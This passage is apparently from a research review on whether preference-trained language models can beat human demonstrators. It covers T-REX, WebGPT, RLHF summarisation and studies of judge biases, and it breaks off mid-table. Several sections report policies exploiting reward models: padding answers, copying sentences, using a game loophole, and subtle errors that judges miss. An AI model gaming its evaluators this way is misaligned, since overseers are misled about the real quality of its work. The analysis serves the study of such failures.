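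The condition holds when the ideal policy outperforms the demonstrator by more than the combined effect of two errors: mistakes in the learned reward, and the learned policy's failure to behave like the ideal one (ε_Φ). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no policy can earn more than 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. If the ideal policy earns 100 and the demonstrations average 95, the learner is certain to do better than the demonstrations when ε_Φ is below 3. If the demonstrations average 99, the condition fails even when ε_Φ is 0. The learner might still surpass them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

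The condition is hard to apply to language models because it depends on the worst error in any situation. For a language model, that includes every text the policy could write, and nobody can check a preference model on all of them.

Rankings help because demonstrations alone give little information about the reward. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every demonstration look optimal, but strictly ranking one demonstration above another rules it out. Each comparison removes some of the remaining candidates. Brown and colleagues calculate that ten comparisons would eliminate 99.9% of the space of possible reward functions if each cut it at random, though they note that such random comparisons aren't available in practice.

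The main experimental evidence comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which tested a method called T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, the researchers took 12 demonstrations from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. They trained a neural network on pairs of short clips, with the score hidden, to give a higher total reward to the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration. They then trained a new policy on that reward alone.

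T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled the best score in four. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration. The exception was Hero, where it scored nothing and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert it found a repeatable way to score that none of the demonstrations had shown, by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. This is the clearest example here of a policy doing something new rather than repeating its demonstrators' better moments.

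The demonstrators, however, were deliberately weak, which left plenty of room for improvement. They were also programs, and their demonstrations were ranked perfectly, by true game score. When novice human players gave the demonstrations, still ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best of those players in three of five games. When online workers instead ranked the programs' demonstrations by watching videos, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Human rankings were good enough to support extrapolation, but they did so less reliably than rankings by game score.

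D-REX, the later method that accompanied the theorem, needs no human rankings. Brown and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then made it take random actions with increasing frequency. They assumed that more randomness meant worse play and ranked the results accordingly. Policies trained using this ranking beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong, though the success on Q\*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Like the chess results, D-REX shows that a policy can outperform its demonstrators without human preferences. The crucial information in this case was that the demonstrators played better than chance.

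### The generation-verification gap

Brown and colleagues' results depend on the learned reward being accurate beyond the examples it was trained on. One reason to expect this of preference models is the *generation-verification gap*, the idea that recognising a good output may be easier than producing one, and so easier to learn from limited examples. The Llama 2 argument relied on the same idea.

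*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap to explain why training a separate preference model can help. Standard RLHF uses such a model, while direct preference optimisation does without one. According to information theory, the extra step should not help, because processing data can lose information about what people want but can't add any, and the policy's new outputs contain no new human judgements. The paper proves that if the policy and the preference model can represent exactly the same scoring rules, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same policy.

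In practice, the longer route through a preference model works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on the Reddit summarisation task that Stiennon and colleagues had used, keeping the data, starting model and training algorithm the same. On the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the preference model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all of the preference data or only a fraction.

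They then looked for an explanation of this advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts the policy practised on made almost no difference, so the advantage did not come simply from more practice. It also remained when the preference data came from a single model rather than a wide mixture. They favour the explanation that a good scoring rule is often simpler than a good policy. "Covers the poster's main question and invents nothing" is a short rule, but instructions for writing such a summary of any post would be very long. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules. Once the preference model has learned a simple rule, the policy only has to search among ways of writing that satisfy it.

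If that is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler, and the longer route's advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the human reference. The advantage vanished under this metric, where scoring a summary requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it.

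Both results match the prediction, but neither test isolates the gap. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room to improve. A policy trained by direct preference optimisation can also serve as a preference model, because the change that training makes to an answer's probability works as a score. Such *implicit* preference models usually judge less accurately than separate ones. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the implicit model having to learn the harder skill of writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for this part of the evidence in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

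Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to score answers without learning to write them. Its score for an answer depends on how much training has multiplied the answer's probability, not on how large that probability is. Suppose training makes every correct answer to a problem 148 times as likely and leaves the wrong answers almost unchanged. On a natural logarithmic scale, correct answers then score about 5 points higher, which is enough to distinguish them from wrong ones. But if the model originally gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, it would now give one about once in seven billion.

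They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, while checking one is easy. Their implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the separate model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid route.

Their own explanation is that implicit models rely too heavily on particular words, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase. Implicit models did worse than separate ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This could also explain the ROUGE-L result, since relying on exact words does no harm when the metric rewards matching them.

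The objection weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why separate preference models judge better, but it doesn't count against the gap itself. The route puzzle is a clear example of the gap, because the model learned to check answers it could not produce. It is still unclear how much of RLHF's success on ordinary writing comes from the gap and how much from the way a separate preference model represents text.

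Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested the gap on fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). They had small Qwen3 language models write several stories for each prompt, then choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model.

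They then used the model's judgement to train it. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of new stories on one criterion, such as plot, and the researchers added another criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original's 70.5% of the time. The original model won 12% of comparisons with a model twice its size, and the trained model won 40%.

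The experiment shows that a model can improve on its own first drafts without new human judgements or a stronger judge, although people did write the criteria. It doesn't show that the model surpassed human writers, because it didn't compare them. Motwani and colleagues also count any improvement from choosing among several drafts as a gap, however small. By the formula for imperfect judges, any judge whose scores correlate positively with quality will produce such an improvement. A model could therefore have this gap while being much worse at judging drafts than at writing them.

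### When checking is not easier

Producing something good is sometimes easier than checking it. Writing a computer program that stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Writing is easier because the programmer can choose a simple program, whereas a checker has to handle any program it is given.

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point about formal grammars. Producing a grammatical sentence by applying a grammar's rules at random is easy, whereas working out the structure of a given sentence can be hard. If the sentence must also express a particular meaning in a particular style, writing it can become as hard as analysing it, or harder. Whether writing or analysing is harder depends on how tightly the task constrains the writer.

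How hard it is for labellers to check an answer also depends on the task. A proof of a given theorem has to satisfy strict requirements, and checking it is usually easier than finding it. Someone answering a medical question has more freedom. A careful writer can include only facts they already know, but a labeller has to check whatever claims the answer contains. Someone who judges a summary of a long book may need to read the book. In such cases, a labeller with limited time may judge fluency instead of accuracy, and the preference model will learn to reward fluency.

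Language models aren't always better at checking answers than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. In most models this gap closed with more training, as both abilities approached their maximum. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to supply answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

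When the researchers changed a fact, the pattern reversed, and the models were then more reliable at giving answers than at judging them. They switched to giving the new answer, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. The new training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between facts, computational problems and aesthetic judgements. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to expect a gap for computational problems, but no objective measure can show how large the gap is for aesthetic judgements. The Llama 2 argument's comparison with art therefore concerns the kind of gap that is hardest to verify.

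Even a reliable way to recognise good outputs may not be enough to produce them. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) discusses a mathematical class of "languages" whose valid strings a program can learn to recognise from examples. In some of these languages, valid strings are so rare that guessing at random and discarding the failures would take exponentially long. A different method generates valid strings efficiently, but it has to exploit the structure of the class. For a language model, the equivalent problem is a prompt to which the policy almost never gives a good answer, so the preference model has almost nothing good to select.

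But preference training doesn't require checking work to be easier than producing it. To raise a perfect copy of the demonstrators above a 50% win rate against them, the judge only has to prefer the better of the copy's outputs more often than chance, no matter how hard the judge finds the task.

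## Training experiments that compared models with human writers

The best-known evidence that preference training can make a model write better than its human demonstrators comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2022. Developers long ago replaced the models in these experiments, so the win rates are a poor guide to how current models compare with people. The experiments' designs still show what a win over human writers depends on.

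### A 96% win rate that the researchers did not trust

The earliest of these experiments had the highest win rate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries at a time, and about 60,000 of these choices were used for training. In the final test, three labellers judged the summaries of each text, and the majority preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

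The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. A simple program that took the first three sentences of each text beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles, and it beat the references on 97% and 89%.

Copying made the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries for each dataset. The source supported every claim in 26 of the model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for an imitation model. The researchers had asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying.

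In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with their labellers' preference for the copies over the human summaries. They found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy does not explain the preference. They attributed it to labellers wanting to work quickly, since spotting a copied sentence is much faster than judging a summary. Consistent with this, on four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

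Ziegler and colleagues also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labellers who trained it. A high win rate with those labellers shows that the model has learned what they choose, but not that their choices reflect quality.

### Reddit summaries with closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several researchers from the 2019 project, set out to fix the labelling. The earlier project had collected choices continuously while the model trained, so the team often noticed bad labelling only after it had harmed the model. The new project sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches.

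It also supervised the labellers much more closely. About 80 contractors earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per summary, which removed one incentive to rush. They practised on shared examples, and for some they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

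Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) on a set of summaries that both groups judged, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). In the main evaluation, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. These comparisons offered two options rather than four, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. But labellers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, which had not been true before.

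The references were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that Reddit users write for their own posts. The demonstrations that the imitation models learned from were summaries in the same dataset. The team kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, beat the human-written references 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained to imitate human demonstrations, beat them 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters beat them about 70% of the time.

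Stiennon and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0 in the final evaluation, because they had found that very low temperatures worked best. This gave the imitation models a fair chance to benefit from cancelling out their demonstrators' random errors, but the large imitation model's output was still preferred to the human demonstrations less than 50% of the time. On this task, cancelling out random errors was not enough to surpass the demonstrators, and preference training added something more.

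Some of what it added was length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted towards the longest the task allowed. To separate length from other qualities, the team fitted a statistical model to the labellers' choices:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{reference}} + b\,\log\frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{reference}}}$$

P is the probability that a labeller prefers the model's summary, L is the length of a summary, and b measures how much labellers favour length. Each a measures the appeal of one source of summaries apart from length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and gives the estimated win rate at equal length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this was about 65%, down from 70% before the adjustment. On the formula's logarithmic scale, length accounts for about a quarter of the model's advantage over the references.

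Whether that quarter should count is debatable. A longer summary can include more of the post, which benefits someone who won't read the original. Adjusting for length removes that benefit along with any preference for length itself.

The preference model was more biased towards longer summaries than the labellers were. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the preference model favoured the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, both favoured it about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people favoured it 76% of the time, but the larger preference model did so only about two-thirds of the time (62.6% in the paper's main text, 66.0% in an appendix). In another test, the same model scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58% of the time. Training a policy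 against this kind of model could therefore reward padding.

Length explained only part of the larger model's advantage. In a separate exercise, labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger model's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for an imitation model of the same size. The larger model improved on the imitation models in accuracy and coherence, but most of all in coverage, where length helps. It had not gone back to copying, either. About 46% of its word pairs matched a sequence in the post, slightly fewer than the 49% for the imitation model.

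### Summaries that people wrote for another purpose

A Reddit user who adds a TL;DR isn't trying to write the best possible summary. Readers can usually see the post too, so the writer can be vague, joke or leave things out. Stiennon and colleagues, however, judged summaries by how well they would inform someone who could not read the post.

One of their examples shows the difference. A 20-year-old man is about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years. His own summary mentions a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which could suggest that the relationship had just ended. The model's summary correctly calls it his first ever date, and adds that he is cycling to the beach and wants advice. The model's summary is clearer, but the man's was a hurried note.

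The length filter left better human summaries as references, judging by the preference model's scores. The summaries it removed scored more than half a point lower on average than those it kept, which corresponds to losing about 62% of comparisons with them. Still, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same project, concluded that the models had "likely not reached human-level performance", because people could write better summaries than the references.

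Differences in the human data also weaken the comparison between preference training and imitation. The imitation models learned from text that Reddit users had written for free, while the preference models learned from thousands of hours of work by trained and supervised labellers. For a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have had to pay the same labellers to spend the same number of hours writing careful summaries, then train an imitation model on those summaries. They judged this too expensive. Their result therefore shows that comparisons by careful people beat demonstrations by casual ones, but not how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from paying for careful work.

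For news articles, labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length.

This time the researchers looked into the labellers' reasons. They examined 143 comparisons and found 20 in which a labeller had rated the article's opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. This was probably because news sites had written the references as highlights, often for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labellers' ratings were reasonable.

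In 2019, labellers may therefore have preferred copied sentences on news partly because the reference summaries were bad, and not just because they were rushing. On Reddit, the 2019 labellers preferred a post's opening sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly. The second project used a filtered set of posts, but a reversal this large suggests that how labellers are instructed and supervised can decide which summaries they prefer.

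The larger preference-trained model also summarised news, although its preference training had used only Reddit posts. Its summaries scored 5.25, a little below the references, and were little more than half as long. OpenAI reported that the model scored higher than the references after an adjustment for length. That adjustment is shaky because the model wrote few summaries as long as the references. Extending the measured trend to the references' average length would give the model a score of about 6.5, higher than any system in the comparison achieved.

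Preference-trained models did not always beat even casual Reddit summaries. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested InstructGPT on 100 posts from the same Reddit dataset. InstructGPT won 35% of comparisons with the summaries that users had written of their own posts, counting ties as half a win, with a standard error of about 5 points. GPT-3, the model underlying InstructGPT, won 19%.

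Several things could explain the difference from the 2020 result. InstructGPT had learned to follow many kinds of instructions, whereas the 2020 models had trained on comparisons for this one task. Scheurer and colleagues also sampled InstructGPT's summaries with some randomness rather than at a temperature of 0. One of the researchers judged all the summaries in this test, but InstructGPT's summaries won only 39% in a related test with two other researchers as judges, so one person's unusual taste probably does not explain the loss.

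Scheurer and colleagues then raised the win rate to 51%, level with the Reddit users, using only 100 summaries written by InstructGPT. They wrote a criticism of each summary, had InstructGPT produce 20 revisions, and kept the revision whose content was closest to the criticism. GPT-3 reached 51% when trained on these revisions and 44% when trained on the original summaries. A written criticism describes what to change, which is more information than a choice between two summaries provides.

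### Answers researched on the web

Nakano and colleagues came closest to comparing a model with careful demonstrators. Their WebGPT system answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model read web pages as plain text and issued commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from the quoted passages. Paid demonstrators did the same job through a graphical version of the browser, and the model first learned from about 6,200 of their demonstrations.

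The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, beat the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The team trusted the smaller figure more. Blinding was better in that comparison, as described earlier, and there were other reasons:

- Both the model and the demonstrators supplied sources, so labellers could check claims without being experts themselves.
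- Labellers followed detailed criteria, which made their choices more consistent and easier to interpret.
- People on the Reddit forum want original, simplified explanations, but the researchers were not judging answers on that. Many questions there also receive only a few low-effort replies.

The comparison with Reddit answers had an advantage over the comparison with demonstrators because the team hired new contractors as judges, who had not seen the detailed instructions. The judges in the comparison with demonstrators followed the same procedure that had produced the training data, so the model had in effect been trained for their test.

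The procedure also limits what the 56% can show about accuracy. Labellers checked whether a claim was common knowledge or had support from a reliable source among those the answer cited, but they did not research the questions independently. Nakano and colleagues note that this rewards a model for choosing sources that labellers will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The model's answers were only about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'.

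The winning system was the imitation model with best-of-64 selection, without reinforcement learning. It beat the plain imitation model 68% of the time, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did so 58% of the time. Combining both methods gave little further benefit.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and then judge in hindsight what it found. The preference model had also been trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n systems, so its scores may have been more reliable for those answers.

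The Bradley-Terry formula can be used with these figures to roughly estimate how the other two systems compared with the demonstrators. Best-of-64 won 56% of comparisons with the demonstrators, which puts it 0.24 points above them, and 68% of comparisons with the imitation model, which puts it 0.75 points above that model. The imitation model would therefore be about 0.51 points below the demonstrators.

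| System | Win rate against the imitation model | Estimated win rate against demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 45% |
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 56% (measured) |

If the formula holds, the system trained by reinforcement learning would have lost to the human demonstrators. The model beat them only when it made several attempts and one was selected.

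The strength of the imitation baseline also matters. The gap between reinforcement learning and imitation looked much larger until the team tuned the imitation model's training length and sampling temperature. A project that skipped this tuning could have reported the original gap as a benefit of human preferences.

A later test by researchers outside OpenAI was less favourable. In *WebGLM*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) built a cheaper competitor to WebGPT and compared several systems on 200 of the questions for which OpenAI had published WebGPT's answers. They removed citation marks, mixed in one human answer per question and asked evaluators to rank all the answers. WebGPT beat the human answer 45% of the time, compared with 43% for the new system, 21% for the commercial search assistant Perplexity.ai and 18% for a smaller version of WebGPT.

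With one judgement for each of 200 questions, chance could move a win rate by about 7 points in either direction. The 45% is therefore consistent with WebGPT and the human writers being equally good, but hard to reconcile with a true win rate of 56% under the same conditions. The conditions may have differed, however. The WebGLM paper describes the human answers only as "written by humans", and OpenAI's collection included answers from both demonstrators and Reddit users. Evaluators also ranked five answers side by side, and the lack of citation marks would have made it harder to trace claims to sources. The later test doesn't disprove the original result, but it shows that a 6-point lead may not hold when the judges and procedure change.

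### Conversations by hired writers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared their chat assistant with stronger human writers. They hired freelancers on Upwork who had good reviews and a record of successful writing. After seeing some examples, the freelancers wrote near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's final reply from each conversation and had their models write replacements. Crowdworkers ranked the freelancer's reply against the models' replies.

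The models had not learned from these writers, and Anthropic's method did not include supervised training on demonstrations by labellers. The experiment therefore compares the models with hired professionals, but does not test whether the models surpassed their demonstrators.

Crowdworkers preferred the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers 56% of the time, and a model trained only to be helpful over the writers 51% of the time. These rates correspond to leads over the writers of 42 Elo points for the first model and 7 for the second. This order conflicts with the team's other tests, in which crowdworkers rated the helpful-only model higher.

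The researchers' explanation is that the writers' prompts differed from the conversations crowdworkers usually had with the models, so the two tests measured different tasks. They showed the writers' Elo score as a wide band. Chance could also explain the result. Assuming independent comparisons, each model would need to be compared with the writers about 800 times before a 5-point gap clearly exceeded sampling error.

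For each prompt, each model wrote 17 replies, a preference model ranked them, and the researchers used the middle one to avoid cherry-picking. This is fairer than using the best of the 17, but it hides the occasional failures that a random choice would sometimes include.

Suppose one reply in ten is so bad that it loses to any writer's, and the preference model correctly ranks those replies last. A bad reply would rank in the middle only if at least 9 of the 17 were bad, which would happen about once in 100,000 prompts. A model that won 56% of comparisons in this test would win only about 50% if its replies were chosen at random. Testing the middle-ranked reply therefore favours a model that is usually good and sometimes terrible, but nobody measured how often these models failed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

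Bai and colleagues were cautious about the result. They called many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and thought they could easily write others on which people would win. They expected their models to have much less practical value than a skilled human assistant. Some of the hired writers' replies were also weak. One writer, asked to explain fracking, began by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works. The model gave a fuller explanation, which the researchers thought might simply be better.

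Other replies contained errors that a person comparing answers could miss. Asked to correct a short text, the model fixed the mistakes but misdescribed some of its corrections. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", it gave a fluent answer with small errors that most readers would need a reference work to find. The researchers concluded that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough. The 56% includes any cases where crowdworkers preferred an answer with errors like these.

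### How judges and budgets affect the results

Side by side, the experiments differ as much in who wrote and judged the text as in how the models were trained.

| Model and task | Human writers | Judges | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with preference training, Reddit summaries (2019) | Posters | Labellers from the training pool | 96% |
| GPT-2 with preference training, news summaries (2019) | News sites | Labellers from the training pool | 84% |
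| 6.7-billion-parameter model, Reddit summaries (2020) | Posters | Closely supervised labellers | 70%; 65% at equal length |
| WebGPT, web research (2021) | Paid demonstrators | Labellers using the training procedure | 56% |
| WebGPT, explanations (2021) | Reddit users | New contractors | 69% |
| Helpful-and-harmless assistant, chat (2022) | Hired writers | The developer's crowdworkers | 56% |
| Helpful-only assistant, chat (2022) | Hired writers | The developer's crowdworkers | 51% |
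| InstructGPT, Reddit summaries (2022) | Posters | One outside researcher | 35% |
| WebGPT, published questions (2023) | Unspecified people | Outside evaluators | 45% |

Every result above 50% comes from judges the developer hired, and both results from outside judges are below 50%. Two outside tests are too few to prove that developers' judges are biased, particularly since one used a different model from the 2020 experiment. The new contractors in the WebGPT study also strongly favoured the model, though against weaker opponents. Still, we would expect this pattern if models learn the particular tastes of the people who train them. High agreement between labellers and researchers is only a partial safeguard, because the researchers had taught the labellers what to look for.

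The preference-trained models won by the widest margins against people who had written casually or for another purpose. Against people the developer had paid to do the same task carefully, their win rates were between 51% and 56%. None of the experiments collected several human attempts at each prompt and compared the model with the best one. After correction for noisy judges, the 65% win rate in the Reddit experiment means that most labellers would have preferred the model's summary on about 72% of posts. In the earlier example with equal spread, a model would need a 79% win rate against individual writers to match the best of five.

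The experiments support "better than the humans" only in the narrowest sense. In the Reddit and WebGPT experiments, trained labellers preferred the models' outputs to typical demonstrations. The Reddit experiment also included imitation models sampled at a favourable temperature, so the preference data, and not just the removal of noise, explains the improvement there.

It is harder to say whether the same money would have achieved as much if spent on demonstrations, but the WebGPT figures allow a rough estimate. The 6,200 demonstrations took about 15 minutes each, or about 1,550 hours in total. The final preference models learned from about 16,000 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each, or about 2,700 hours in total. In that time, people could have produced almost 11,000 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number.

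Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.19 points, enough to beat the original imitation model 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat the original model 58% of the time, and best-of-64 beat it 68% of the time. The imitation model trained on the extra demonstrations would have beaten the demonstrators about 42% of the time.

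By this estimate, collecting comparisons was a better use of time than collecting more demonstrations, but only slightly unless the system could also make 64 attempts at every question. The estimate extrapolates beyond its data and assumes that new demonstrations would be no better than the old ones. Spending the same hours on fewer, more careful demonstrations might have produced a different result, but none of these experiments tested that.

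## Experiments on what sways the people who judge

WebGPT and Anthropic's assistants beat paid human writers by 6 percentage points at most, so even a slight preference among judges for some surface feature could account for the margin. To find such preferences, researchers vary one feature of an output, keep the rest as constant as they can, and see whether the judgement changes.

A feature can help a model beat human references only if judges favour it when nothing else differs and the model's outputs have more of it than the human texts. Suppose a feature raises the win rate from 50% to 56% when every model output has it, no human text does, and the two sides are otherwise equal. If the two sides differ on it in only half of the comparisons, the model wins 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three separate features that each gave a 56% win rate alone would together give 67%.

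Many of the experiments test preference models rather than people. A bias that only the preference model has can make the trained policy worse, but it can't make human judges prefer the policy's output.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human comparisons of WebGPT answers, technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes, and conversations for which a language model had written one deliberately good reply and one deliberately bad one. Training with PPO lengthened the average output on all three datasets, with the largest increase on the WebGPT questions, from 100 tokens to 230.

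They then replaced the preference model with a rule that measured only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions. An answer of exactly 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5, whatever its content. As a further check, the researchers drew eight outputs from the supervised model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the supervised model.

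| Data | RLHF with a preference model | RLHF with the length rule | Longest of eight drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Each test used 500 prompts, so chance could move a figure by about 4 points either way. The length rule did as well as the preference model on all three datasets.

Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. On the WebGPT questions, the longest of eight drafts averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained with the length rule averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Padding an answer with repetition would take the policy far from the supervised model, so the penalty may have pushed it towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length rule's win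 rate fell to 53% on the WebGPT questions and 51% on conversations.

The judges were also language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and they may have had a length bias themselves. The opponents were supervised models rather than human writers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these preference models had learned little beyond length, but weak evidence about why people prefer a model's writing to a person's.

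In the WebGPT data, human labellers preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, which is almost exactly WebGPT's win rate over its demonstrators. If the model had always written more than the demonstrators, a preference for length could in principle explain its whole lead. That is close to a worst case, because labellers often had a good reason to choose the longer answer, such as an extra fact.

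The preference model turned this mild tendency into a strong one. Its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that it scored the two answers almost equally in most training pairs, and that the pairs it learned to rank with confidence were mainly those in which the longer answer was preferred. When they compared outputs of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in its scores remained.

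To separate padding from content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with one feature exaggerated, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions had gone through the same process. The study tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged across the features, people were slightly less likely to choose answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong preference model was more likely to choose them (+0.36). People don't seem to reward these features much for their own sake, although the average doesn't show how they treat length in particular.

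Lists were an exception. The preference models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have chosen the lists too. Formatting alone could therefore make a model's text beat a human reference that gives the same content in plain paragraphs. Showing both texts in the same format would prevent this. Lists are unlikely to explain the Reddit results, since a 48-token summary has little room for them.

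Length is harder to correct for. Researchers can estimate the win rate at equal length, as the 2020 summarisation team did, or give the human writers and the model the same word limit. They can also report win rates separately for pairs of similar length. These methods all change how the model's work is compared with people's, whereas most work on debiasing changes the preference model.

That work has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the WebGPT data, this removed the correlation with length but cut the preference model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on technical questions, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat the standard RLHF policy 57% of the time.

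Newer preference models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477. A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. The oldest model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and had overcorrected.

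To reduce the preference model's length bias, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between its internal representations of padded and concise answers, and subtracted that component from the representation of each new answer before scoring it. In the oldest model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. But when the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction raised their average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses a wider set of style biases, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

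### Confidence

A confident tone can make people miss the mistakes they are checking for. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves.

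| Tone | Outputs crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
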